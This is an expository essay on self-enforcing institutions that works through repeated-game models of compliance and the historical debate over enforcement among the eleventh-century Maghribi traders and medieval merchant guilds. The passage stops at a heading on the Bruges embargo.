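# Self-enforcing institutions: compliance without an external enforcer, from medieval trade to AI agreements

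## What "self-enforcing" means

A self-enforcing institution is an arrangement in which every party prefers to comply, as long as it expects the others to comply and to respond to breaches. No court, police force or stronger state has to compel anyone. Economists and political scientists study these institutions using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They have used the idea to explain how medieval merchants could trust overseas agents, why some rulers kept promises to subjects who could not sue them, and how sovereign states hold to a treaty. It applies wherever the parties have no higher authority, or none they trust. Rival states are in that position over limits on artificial intelligence. Rival AI companies are partly in it too, although they are subject to governments.

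Explaining a self-enforcing arrangement requires knowing what each party gains by complying, how the others notice a breach, who punishes it and why they do so, and what would end the arrangement.

### Who guards the guardians?

The familiar alternative is an external enforcer, such as a court or a state, that stands outside the arrangement and compels compliance by force or penalty. But the enforcer also needs a reason to enforce. A policeman can take a bribe, and so can his inspector. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture of the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), takes this problem from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to put guards on a wife because the guards were corruptible too. A second set of guards could watch the first, but they might also be corrupted, as might a third, and Hurwicz remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

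Hurwicz thought the regress could stop in several ways. Voters, whom the police are supposed to protect, can throw out an inspector who tolerates corrupt policemen. Three guards can watch one another in a circle while one of them also watches the treasure. In a bribery ring he described, an agency's staff passed takings up to their supervisors, who passed them to their own superiors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting. Those officials were not elected, but they had careers to advance and blame to avoid. Finally, the regress can stop with people he called "intervenors", whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the standing to restrain others.

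The evidence here is thin (Hurwicz called it casual empiricism), and the circle works only if watching succeeds and the guards don't agree to split the treasure. The logic is harder to dispute, since every chain of enforcement ends in people who enforce because it suits them, whether for a promotion, re-election or a clear conscience. In that sense, a court is also a self-enforcing arrangement, but with more people in it.

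External enforcement can also weaken over time. Budgets shrink, officials with different ambitions take over, and the people they supervise learn to hide what they do, lobby, or share the proceeds with them. A penalty that once deterred everyone may deter few people decades later, even if the law hasn't changed.

### Equilibrium, and two games

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Hurwicz denied that every equilibrium is self-enforcing, because analysts tend to model only the legal moves. In a model of an auction where bidders can only bid, honest bidding might be an equilibrium, but an actual bidder could also bribe the auctioneer. Hurwicz's remedy was to analyse what he called the true game, which includes every feasible action, legal or illegal, with its real consequences. An equilibrium of the true game is self-enforcing in the sense used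 here, while one that holds only among the legal moves may need an external enforcer to prevent illegal ones.

Two villages share a fishing ground and have agreed to limit their catch. Each season, a village earns one of four payoffs: T if it cheats while the other complies, C if both comply, R if both cheat, and S if it complies while the other cheats.

| | The other village complies | The other village cheats |
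|---|---|---|
| **This village complies** | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| **This village cheats** | T = 5 | R = 1 |

Because T > C > R > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each village does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other complies, and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats. So in a single season both cheat and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both complied. Promising beforehand to comply doesn't change these payoffs.

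Now suppose that the extra fish would rot before anyone could sell them, so that T falls from 5 to 2. Complying is then best if the other village complies (3 against 2), and not complying is still best if it doesn't (1 against 0). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, and the villages' only difficulty is knowing which one they are in. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to be there, as Greif and Kingston point out in their chapter of *Political Economy of Institutions, Democracy and Voting*, edited by Schofield and Caballero (2011). The law matters as an announcement that aligns everyone's expectations. But nobody would have a reason to follow a law that put women on the right and men on the left.

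### What repetition changes

Most of the arrangements worth explaining look like the prisoner's dilemma in any one round, but repetition can sustain compliance. Suppose each village complies until the other cheats, then fishes without limit forever. Whether the villages keep to this plan depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a village gives to the next season's payoff.

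A village that always complies earns C every season. Weighted by δ, δ², δ³ and so on, that stream is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A village that cheats earns T once and R in every later season, which is worth

T + δR / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the test:

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

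The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus the loss, C − R, that the cheater suffers each season afterward. For the villages, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.5, complying and cheating are each worth 6. At 0.8, complying is worth 15 and cheating only 9. A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold. If a village could make 9 in the season it cheats, the threshold would be 0.75.

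The weight δ reflects both a village's patience and the chance that there will be a next season. A village that values next year's fish at 95 per cent of this year's, and thinks the arrangement has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, has a discount factor of 0.57 and complies. If the chance of survival falls to 50 per cent, the factor drops to 0.475 and the village cheats, though it is just as patient. Expecting the arrangement to end can therefore cause it to end. If everyone knows which season will be the last, nothing restrains anyone in that season. Good behaviour in the season before then protects nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

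The test so far assumes that the other village notices at once. Let a breach go undetected for k seasons instead, perhaps because boats go out at night and a poor catch could just as well be the weather. The cheater now collects T for k seasons before the punishment starts, which is worth

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏR / (1 − δ).

Comparing this with C / (1 − δ) gives almost the same condition as before, with δᵏ in place of δ:

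δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

| Seasons before discovery (k) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

So a detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the others, does the same damage as impatience. A village with a discount factor of 0.8 complies if cheating comes to light within three seasons and cheats if it takes four, with no change in its gains, its character or the penalty. This is why so much of the practical business of self-enforcing arrangements consists of inspections, letters and gossip. The formula is also generous in one respect, since it assumes that the punishment still hurts when it arrives. If the cheater has emptied the fishing ground by then, the response window has closed. (The response window is the time in which a discovered breach can still be answered before it becomes decisive.)

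### Joining and complying

The compliance condition applies to parties that have already joined, and requires that they gain more by complying than by cheating. There is also a participation condition, which requires that parties gain more by joining than by staying out. An institution can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Imagine a third village that the first two can't stop from fishing. If it stays out of the agreement, it can fish freely while the others conserve, and it makes 4 a season. If it joins, it makes 3. Members who cheat bring on the full punishment and fall to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the third village would always comply if it joined, but it will never join because it makes more by staying out. An agreement like this can have full compliance from its members and still protect very few fish.

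The conditions also affect each other, because a member expelled for cheating often ends up earning what an outsider earns. If outsiders earn 2 rather than 1, the compliance threshold rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3) / (5 − 2), or about 0.67. A village with a discount factor of 0.6 would then want to join, since members earn 3 a season and outsiders earn 2, but it would cheat once it was a member. If an expelled member can free-ride and earn 4 a season, no discount factor is high enough to prevent cheating. Founders of an agreement can respond by making life outside worse, for instance by refusing to buy an outsider's fish, or by raising what members earn.

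### Threats worth carrying out

A threat deters only if the other side expects somebody to carry it out. If a supplier vows to burn down his own factory when a customer pays late, the customer can ignore him, because carrying out the threat would leave the supplier worse off. Game theorists therefore require that nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium and that carrying out each threat would be the best available move when it falls due, even if the threat works so well that this never happens. They call this subgame perfection.

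Permanent non-cooperation between two villages passes this test. If one village is going to overfish regardless, the other does better by overfishing too (1) than by holding back (0). But after a breach both villages earn 1 where they could earn 3, so the victim gains by forgiving a culprit who apologizes and offers to start afresh. A culprit who foresees this has little to fear, even though each step of the punishment is credible on its own. The victim loses less by carrying out a shorter punishment, but shorter punishments also deter less. With the villages' payoffs, two seasons of unlimited fishing followed by a return to the agreement deter a breach only if the discount factor is about 0.62 or higher, and a single season never does.

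The problem gets worse when the punishers are people whom the cheater never harmed. This is multilateral punishment, and larger groups rely on it because any given pair of members may deal with each other only once. A merchant who turns away a known swindler gives up a sale for the sake of somebody else's loss. Greif and Kingston set out what has to be in place: the punishers must learn whom to punish and when, somebody must have a reason to tell them, they must want to punish and be able to, and the culprit must have nowhere to escape to. They add a requirement that is easy to miss. Cheating has no natural definition, so a group has to agree on what counts as cheating before its members can react to it together. (Subjects deciding whether their king has overstepped have the same difficulty, which is central to England's constitutional settlement of 1688–89.)

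Their survey also shows how often researchers leave out the punishers' motives. McMillan and Woodruff found in 1999 that Vietnamese firms, which had only weak courts, shared the names of cheats and stopped dealing with them, but the study didn't investigate why firms would do either when both are costly. In a model Kandori published in 1992, randomly paired strangers cooperate provided that everyone can see a label marking the cheats. Something outside the model has to keep the labels accurate, so Juvenal's question of who guards the guards applies to whoever keeps the records. A 2005 paper by Gazzale suggests one motive for spreading news about cheats. Cheating a known gossip is dangerous, so people who spread news protect themselves.

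### Possible is not the same as predicted

Repetition can support a great deal of cooperation, according to a result called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which the threats are credible. If players are patient enough and the game goes on indefinitely, any division of the gains that gives each player more than it could secure against the worst the others can do is the outcome of some equilibrium. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further technical condition. They also showed that in a long game with a known end, where cooperation would otherwise unravel, slight uncertainty about what the other players want is enough to restore nearly the same range of outcomes.

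A village can always secure 1 by overfishing, so any arrangement that gives each village an average above 1 can be self-enforcing. Mutual compliance, at 3 each, qualifies, but so do unfair arrangements. If one village always complies while its neighbour cheats every third season, the first averages 2 and the second about 3.7. The first village is being exploited, but it still does better than it would by ending the deal.

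Mutual overfishing is also still an equilibrium. If each village expects the other to cheat every season, its best reply is to cheat every season, at any discount factor. Rasmusen (1992) sums up the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and adds that versions of it differ in the meaning of "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". Anyone who cites the theorem as grounds for expecting cooperation has misread it, because it shows that cooperation can last among patient parties but not whether they will ever reach it.

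At a discount factor of 0.9, two villages that both comply and punish breaches each earn 30 over the whole future, while two that always cheat each earn 10. If one village always cheats and the other complies and punishes, the cheat earns 14 and the other earns 9. Each village therefore does better by matching the other's plan, earning 30 rather than 14 against a village that complies and punishes, and 10 rather than 9 against one that always cheats. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each village's choice depends on what it believes the other will do.

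Such beliefs can be false and still last forever. *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*, chapter 5 of economic historian Avner Greif's 2006 book, gives the example of players who believe their discount factors are too low for cooperation. They don't cooperate, so they never learn that the others were patient enough to do so.

### Rules plus enforcement, or beliefs that confirm themselves

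Two views of what an institution is differ on this point. *Institutions* (North, 1991) gave what became the standard definition, that institutions are the constraints people devise to structure their dealings with one another, including formal rules such as constitutions and property law and informal ones such as taboos and codes of conduct. In a book the year before, North had more briefly called them "the rules of the game in a society". On this view, enforcement is separate from the rules and takes resources. One asks what the rules are, how people chose them, and then how much it takes to police them.

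Greif and Kingston object that this leaves the policing unexplained. They cite Yoram Barzel's account of the origin of the state, in which people who want a ruler to keep order first create a means of overthrowing him. Barzel assumed that the means would work when needed, but he didn't explain why people would act together to use it against the ruler.

*Historical (and Comparative) Institutional Analysis* (Greif 2000), a draft of the later book, treats enforcement from within as the general case and enforcement by an outsider with no interests of its own as the special one. Greif defines an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organisations that together produce a regular pattern of behaviour. People learn from the rules what others expect of them and what counts as a breach, but a rule that nobody follows is, in Greif's phrase, "a dead word". People are motivated to follow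 the rules by their beliefs about how others will respond, and by norms they have absorbed so thoroughly that breaking them would feel wrong. Organisations such as guilds and parliaments spread the rules, carry information and change which threats are believable. People who hold these beliefs then act in ways that confirm them, which gives others good reason to hold them too.

The speed limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles an hour, but Greif and Kingston observe that the police never stop a car doing 68 and sometimes stop one doing 85. Someone who thinks of institutions as rules has to suppose an unwritten rule that the real limit is 75 or so, which doesn't explain why drivers and police behave this way. On Greif's account, drivers go at the speed they expect the police to tolerate, and the police have their own reasons for tolerating it, which can be studied. *Endogenous Institutions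 and Game-theoretic Analysis* applies the same reasoning to what looks like the hardest case, a king who enforces his rule with an army. Each soldier obeys because he expects the other soldiers to obey, and the king's power consists of that expectation. No further enforcer is needed to keep the soldiers obedient, because each is right about what the others will do.

Gregory Clark, another economic historian, complained in a passage reproduced by Econlib that Greif defines one vague word with six others just as vague. This is a fair criticism of the definition, because "norms" and "beliefs" can be stretched to cover whatever behaviour needs explaining, and beliefs are hard to observe, especially those of merchants who died nine centuries ago. Greif's defence is that game theory restricts which beliefs he may invoke. A historian can attribute an expectation to people only if, given the payoffs,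 it would have led each of them, including the punishers, to act as the records show. An explanation can fail this test, but because many equilibria are possible, the test rules out fewer explanations than a sceptic would like.

The two views overlap, and Greif and Kingston call them complements. Greif and Mokyr (2017), in *Cognitive rules, institutions, and economic growth*, credit North with recognising from the start that institutional change depends on what people believe, but object that he treated beliefs as belonging to individuals rather than as social products. The views still differ on the motive to comply, which Greif includes in the definition of an institution and North leaves to enforcement. A signed agreement is therefore a new institution under North's definition, even if its enforcement remains to be arranged, whereas under Greif's it is a proposal about what the parties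 should expect of one another and an institution exists only if they come to expect it.

Greif and Kingston write that an institution persists only if events keep confirming the beliefs behind it, newcomers learn those beliefs, and the outcomes don't undermine the conditions that made complying worthwhile. The payoffs in the villages' table stayed fixed from season to season, but real payoffs change gradually, sometimes because of the institution's own success. Economists call a feature that changes this way a quasi-parameter.

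## The Maghribi traders and their overseas agents

The best-known example of trade without an external enforcer is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century. They came from the Maghreb, the Muslim West, which then included Sicily and Spain as well as North Africa west of Egypt. They traded flax, pepper, oil and other goods across the Mediterranean, from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) with flax to sell in Palermo could travel with it, but it was much cheaper to send it to a trader who already lived there and would act as his agent.

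The agent then held goods belonging to a merchant across the sea. He could sell them for 50 dinars, report 40 and keep the difference. He could also neglect the goods or disappear with them. The merchant saw neither the market nor the sale, so he could hardly tell a dishonest agent from an unlucky one. The merchant would send goods only if he had some reason to think the agent would be better off being honest.

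Almost everything historians know about these merchants comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat. Jewish communities use a geniza to deposit discarded writings that may contain the name of God, but this one also held a great deal of secular paper, including business letters, accounts, contracts, court records and prescriptions. The letters are mostly in Arabic written with Hebrew characters. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents connected with the merchants, mainly letters between merchants and agents. Nobody filed them in any order, and no trader's complete correspondence survives.

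### What it costs to keep an agent honest

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, concluded from these letters that the traders relied on reputation within a group he called a coalition. In his definition, members employ only other members as agents, and no member ever employs an agent who has cheated a member. If a known cheat sends out goods of his own, members don't consider it cheating for an agent to rob him.

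This is multilateral punishment, and it raises the usual question of why a merchant who has lost nothing would turn away a useful agent. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, answered it with a simple model in which all agents are equally willing to cheat. An employed agent earns a premium over what he could make in other work, and he loses his post if he cheats. Honest agents sometimes lose their posts too, because a merchant goes bankrupt or trade moves to another port. The merchant wants to pay the smallest premium that will keep his agent honest, and its size depends on how other merchants will treat an agent dismissed for cheating.

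Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an agent can gain 100 dinars by stealing a season's proceeds, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If he is honest, he has an 80 per cent chance of keeping his post for the next season. An agent without a post has an even chance of finding one each season. Let p be the premium, V the value of holding a post and staying honest, and U the value of looking for a post with a clean name, all measured above what the agent would earn in other work. Then

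V = p + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2U)

U = 0.5V + 0.5 × 0.9U.

The second equation gives U = 0.91V, which is close to V because an agent with a good reputation is seldom out of work for long. Substituting this into the first equation gives V = 8.6p.

Under bilateral punishment, only the victim punishes the cheat. The cheat takes his 100 dinars and next season looks for work like anyone else, so cheating is worth 100 + 0.9U, or 100 + 0.82V. He loses only 18 per cent of the value of his post by being dismissed. For that loss to outweigh the 100 dinars, the post must be worth 550, which requires a premium of 64 dinars a season.

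Under multilateral punishment, no merchant hires an agent who has cheated. Cheating gains the agent 100 dinars and nothing afterwards, so the post needs to be worth only 100 dinars to keep him honest, and a premium of about 12 dinars is enough.

Suppose a known cheat offers to work honestly for a merchant he has never harmed. If he is hired, all the other merchants will still refuse him once the job ends. For him, V = p + 0.9 × 0.8V, or about 3.6p, so the premium must be 28 for V to reach 100.

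| Who is looking for work | How merchants treat cheats | Premium that keeps him honest |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent | Only the victim refuses them | 64 |
| An agent with a clean name | Every merchant refuses them | 12 |
| A known cheat | Every other merchant refuses them | 28 |

The merchant therefore turns the cheat away because an agent who has never cheated costs 12 dinars and the cheat costs 28. (Even 28 assumes that the merchant would keep the cheat on while cheaper agents were available.) This reasoning requires him to expect other merchants to refuse the cheat too. He needn't care about the victim or think the cheat has a worse character than anyone else, and nobody has to punish merchants who hire cheats. If he expects only victims to refuse, a cheat's prospects are as good as anyone's, all agents cost 64 dinars, and he gains nothing by turning cheats away. Greif calls these two self-confirming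 expectations collectivist and individualist, and attributes the first to the Maghribis and the second to the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa.

He traces the difference to culture. The Maghribis lived among Muslims, whose faith obliged each believer to put right the wrongs he saw, and belonged to a Jewish community that held all Jews responsible for one another. They also kept up their ties as an immigrant group, and news could travel through those ties. He may be right, but both expectations are consistent with the model, so we can learn which one the traders held only from the letters.

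An honest agent's premium was usually other traders' unpaid help in selling his own goods, rather than money. According to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), the parties in about 75 per cent of agency relations were "formal friends", who sold each other's goods without pay. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) reworks the model so that it predicts this unpaid exchange. The arrangement suits multilateral punishment, because when an agent is also a merchant, other members hold his goods and owe him money, and they can withhold both. Greif found that 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his sample worked both as merchants and as agents, against 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

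### Three quarrels

Greif's direct evidence consists mainly of five cases. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, replied that none of them shows that a coalition existed. They repeated this argument in a revised version in 2012, and Greif answered them case by case. The arguments depend on translation and on who was related to whom.

Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was suspected of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He wrote to Hayyim, a former associate from Palermo, complaining that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters and that no one had ever been so repudiated. Edwards and Ogilvie said that the accusation had reached people through a "court", which would mean that gossip supplemented the law. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather, and that a court of law has a different name.

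He seems to be right about that, but the case has another weakness. On Gil's identification, the missing money came from the estate of Hayyim's own father, so Hayyim's coldness is what one would expect from any victim. Abūn's remarks about everybody else are better evidence, including his complaint in a second letter that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whose dissertation Greif quotes, adds that Abūn still had little success in finding associates after he cleared his name. If so, people he hadn't harmed also punished him, and the punishment continued after the charge had collapsed.

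Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat, Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān, accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people turned hostile and that those who owed him money "conspired to keep it". These traders withheld payment over somebody else's quarrel, as the theory predicts. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the debtors did so after a power of attorney arrived, that the debts belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's late father, and that the episode shows a working legal system. Greif replied that the legal papers and the hostility concern the same dispute, and that Ya'qūb had already appealed to the court several times without result. In his last appeal Ya'qūb threatened to publicise Yaḥyā's conduct among Jewish communities in east and west, and to go to a Muslim court. Law and reputation are hard to separate here, since a legal document set off the boycott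 and the plaintiff asked the court to help him get his money while threatening to shame the defendant.

Both sides also cite the case of Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo. He sold pepper belonging to Yeshū'ā ben Isma'īl of Alexandria at a low price, later sold his own for more, and shared the gain with Yeshū'ā. The law didn't require this, and Khallūf intended to do less business with Yeshū'ā in future. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his reputation among other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie suppose that he wanted an easy end to an unsatisfactory partnership. They also quote him telling Yeshū'ā that he would never have become his partner "had I listened to what people say". So Khallūf had gone into business with Yeshū'ā despite gossip about him, though Greif reads the remark as regret for having done so.

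### How much the courts did

Edwards and Ogilvie's larger claim in 2008 was that the Maghribis used courts. Traders had deeds drawn up, asked courts to certify letters and accounts, and appointed representatives to collect debts. They went first to the Jewish court, but they could also turn to Muslim judges and officials, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Gil, whom Edwards and Ogilvie cite, even concluded that all the Maghribis' business associations were based on a deed made in court.

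Greif's rebuttal of the same year, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, puts legal activity of every kind at under 1 per cent of the documents' content and finds no legal contract behind about 75 per cent of agency relations. This last figure is hard to reconcile with Gil's conclusion, partly because Gil used the word "partnership" for every kind of business association and allowed for exceptions in which one trader simply helped another. Four years later, Greif counted at most six court documents that might concern agency disputes among the 745 in Gil's main collection. He found thirteen cases about the estates of agents who had died abroad, which had to go to court, even though agency relations would have been far more common than such deaths.

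The figure of 1 per cent measures space on the page, but about 5 per cent of merchants' letters mention legal action. The small number of lawsuits also does not show that the courts were weak. As Greif himself grants, there would be few cases if nobody used the courts, but also if fear of being sued kept everyone honest.

The courts' limited powers are better evidence of how far merchants relied on them. The Jewish court had trouble reaching people who moved away and had no independent means of checking an agent's report. It awarded neither damages nor interest on late payment. In about 1075, Yahūda ben Mūsā, a trader in Alexandria, entered a partnership with a man who then sent him neither accounts nor money. Yahūda sued in 1085, after hearing that his partner was in Fustat. Merchants also chose formal friendship over other available contracts that gave them more legal protection, which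 they probably would not have done if they had counted on judges to keep their agents honest.

Edwards and Ogilvie's position changed between 2008 and 2012, and Greif compares the versions on his web page *Debate Regarding the Maghribi Traders*. In 2008 they argued that the legal system was the Maghribis' main means of enforcing contracts. In 2009 they said the traders used it alongside informal methods, and by 2012 that no sensible conclusion was possible about its relative importance. Their reason for the last position was that papers written in Arabic script for Muslim courts were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif answers that legal records are the largest group of documents found there, and that many papers in Arabic script survived.

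In the abstract of the 2012 version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. Greif protested that he had never claimed exclusivity, and that his theory predicted a preference for members but did not require one. That theory is sensible, but it is looser than his 1989 definition, in which members employ only members, so his position had changed too.

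Historians who know the letters well have mostly settled between the two positions. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, accepts much of the criticism of Greif but concludes that the business community, as a group, did help to enforce agreements, though in a rather different role from the one he gave it. Her book, Goldberg (2012), describes merchants who used both personal gossip and legal mechanisms. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, read more than 200 of the letters and is closer to Greif in thinking that trade could have run with little or no help from the courts. She replaces his coalition with a network in which clusters of traders in each port knew one another well and fewer ties connected the ports.

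The letters therefore show that traders sometimes acted against a man over a quarrel that wasn't theirs, and that agents feared this. They provide much weaker evidence for the other parts of the famous claim, that the traders acted as a closed group and that they did so without any help from the courts.

### Where the mechanism stops working

Members have the same reason to avoid hiring an honest outsider as a known cheat. If the outsider expects that no other member will ever hire him, he has as little to lose by cheating as the known cheat does, and he too needs a premium of 28. Members will use him only when the extra profit covers the extra cost. Edwards and Ogilvie cite many dealings with Muslims, including one merchant's "whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". When Greif checked their references, he found between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi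 ones in the same documents. His theory predicts a few such exceptions, but a great many would undermine it, because a cheat could then make his living outside the group.

Closed membership limited the Maghribis' trade. They believed that trade with the Christian world was the most profitable, yet they didn't take on the Italian Jewish traders as agents. In Egypt the group grew when Maghribis married into local Jewish trading families. They then moved more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families had traded before. Greif suggests that individualist expectations had an advantage in the long run, because merchants who can't rely on a group need courts, and good courts let strangers trade. He doesn't claim that the Genoese system was more efficient in its own day, and the records don't show whether it was.

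The mechanism also works only if news of a swindler reaches merchants before he does. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died, and Edwards and Ogilvie ask how people so poorly informed about their own family could have kept track of dishonest agents. Greif answers that a merchant needs to learn about a man only before hiring him. This weakens the requirement but doesn't remove it. Suppose that each season a known swindler has one chance in ten of meeting an employer who hasn't heard about him, and that he robs each one he finds. When he first steals, the prospect of later thefts is worth 90 dinars to him. An honest agent's post must then be worth 190 dinars instead of 100, and the premium rises from 12 to 22.

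Cheats could restore their standing by compensating the victim, so a merchant had a motive to invent a grievance. Greif's original model leaves out this motive. The traders were aware of the danger, and a merchant who accused too many people damaged his own reputation. When Yaḥyā was in trouble over the Tunisian sale, the head of the North African Jewish community comforted him by saying that people remembered Ya'qūb's earlier false claims.

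All this is easier in a group of twenty, where everyone knows everyone, but the two leading Maghribi merchants of the century had more than 550 associates between them, spread over ports months apart. Bernstein's network may explain how they managed. News collected within each port, and a few well-maintained ties carried the important part to the others, which took far less effort than keeping every trader informed about every other. On that view, a group can grow beyond the size at which its members all know one another, as long as somebody in each port knows whom to ask.

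None of this restrains an agent who no longer wants to be a trader. Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother and his son to Fustat with a large consignment of goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran up a large debt and fled. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him, so they confiscated the goods and tortured Abraham's son and another relative, both of whom died. The brother escaped and got the goods back with a bribe, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court in Fustat for help recovering them. According to Abraham, all the Maghribis in Egypt knew the story, but this did not restrain the brother, who was planning a career in alchemy.

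## Merchant guilds and the Champagne fairs

Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish merchants a 10 per cent tariff on imports, instead of the 5 per cent set by Islamic law. The Maghribi traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. They needed no formal organisation, because the tariff gave each of them his own reason to stay away. A ruler who robbed only one merchant would have been harder to punish.

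Merchants in Europe later formed guilds that could call an embargo on such a ruler. At trade fairs, they could also take a dispute with a stranger to a judge. Neither the guilds nor the judges had an army, but economists have modelled both as institutions that made reputation effective among people too numerous to keep track of one another. Historians dispute how well these models fit the records.

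### Why one merchant's boycott is not enough

In about 1241, in the English town of Boston, a Flemish merchant accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, put the accuser and five others in the stocks, and robbed the rest. Foreign merchants would come to a town only if its ruler protected them from such attacks. The ruler wanted their tolls, so he would promise it, but once they had arrived he could save money by not protecting them, or take their goods himself. The merchants could seldom retaliate by force, because walls and castles favored the defender.

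Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds made such promises believable. Their model depends on how much a town loses when a merchant it has cheated stays away. Greif presented the model again in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter of his 2006 book.

Suppose that x merchants visit a town each season and that their trade is worth (2,000x − x²)/10 marks in total. This value peaks at 100,000 marks with 1,000 merchants, and each additional merchant reduces it. The town takes a toll of 10 per cent and spends 6 per cent on protection, so it keeps 4 per cent. Its discount factor is 0.9, so losing 1 mark in every future season is equivalent to losing 9 marks today.

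When only 100 merchants come, each trades 190 marks' worth of goods. The town saves 11 marks by leaving one of them unprotected, but if he never returns, total trade falls by 180 marks a season, which costs the town about 65 marks over all future seasons. The town therefore protects him, and he doesn't need a guild.

When 1,000 merchants come, each trades 100 marks' worth of goods, and the town saves 6 marks by neglecting one of them. If that merchant then stays away, the others take over nearly all his business, so total trade falls by only a tenth of a mark.

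| Who stays away after the town cheats one merchant in 1,000 | Marks saved now | Marks lost over the future |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 6 | 0.04 |
| The victim and nine friends | 6 | 3.6 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 6 | 36,000 |

In this example, a circle of thirteen would be just enough to deter the town. In Greif's model, each merchant is a vanishingly small part of the total, so no fixed number of friends per victim is enough. When total trade is at its peak, the last few merchants add nothing to it, so the town can cheat them without losing future income.

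An embargo by everyone changes the comparison, because the town then loses the average merchant's trade for each merchant in the market. If τ is the toll and c the cost of protection, both as shares of the value traded, the threat of a general embargo is sufficient when

c ≤ δ(τ − c) / (1 − δ).

In the example, 0.06 is well below 0.36. Even a town that neglected all 1,000 merchants in one season would save only 6,000 marks and lose 36,000.

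### Merchants who break the embargo

An embargo makes trade scarce, which makes defying it profitable. If 100 merchants keep coming, each trades 190 marks' worth instead of 100. They can also trust the town more, because each merchant's trade is now too valuable for the town to lose. The town could cut its toll to about 7 per cent to attract them and still have reason to protect them.

At the old toll, about 909 merchants could keep trading safely during the embargo. If they all did, the town's profit would fall by only 33 marks a season out of 4,000, or about 300 marks over all future seasons. The town could then save 480 marks by neglecting 80 merchants, which is more than it would lose from the embargo.

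In principle, announcing an embargo could be enough to stop merchants from breaking it. If merchants expect the town to cheat anyone who breaks the embargo, nobody will come. And if the town expects nobody to come next season whatever it does, it has no reason not to cheat anyone who comes now. These expectations support each other, but Greif finds them implausible because they require a town desperate for trade to cheat the few merchants who offer it.

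He concludes that guilds had to discipline their own members. *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*, the book containing his chapter, gives several examples. After Norwegians pillaged a German ship, German towns stopped food exports to Norway in 1284 and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Threatening a member's position at home was usually simpler. Guild members often had exclusive rights to retail trade in their own town and paid no tolls there, and a merchant who ignored the guild's orders could lose both advantages. Flemish rules of 1240 barred such a merchant from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and set a fine of 5 shillings for anyone who kept company with him.

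Guilds enforced embargoes even against members far from home. In 1343, while Genoa was boycotting the Persian city of Tabriz for seizing Genoese goods, Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest road back, through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso because illness had forced him to take that road and he had carried no merchandise.

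These examples show that guilds disciplined their members, but not that they needed to. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) reworks the guilds' strategies and finds that a guild could sustain trade at its most profitable level without internal enforcement, as long as it could restrict its membership. Both versions require the guild to deny outsiders something.

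Greif also leaves the guild's officers out of his model and treats the guild as an automaton that discovers abuses and calls embargoes. Actual aldermen were merchants with their own interests, and a ruler could have bribed them. Greif acknowledges this gap and leaves it for later research.

### The embargo of Bruges, 1358–60

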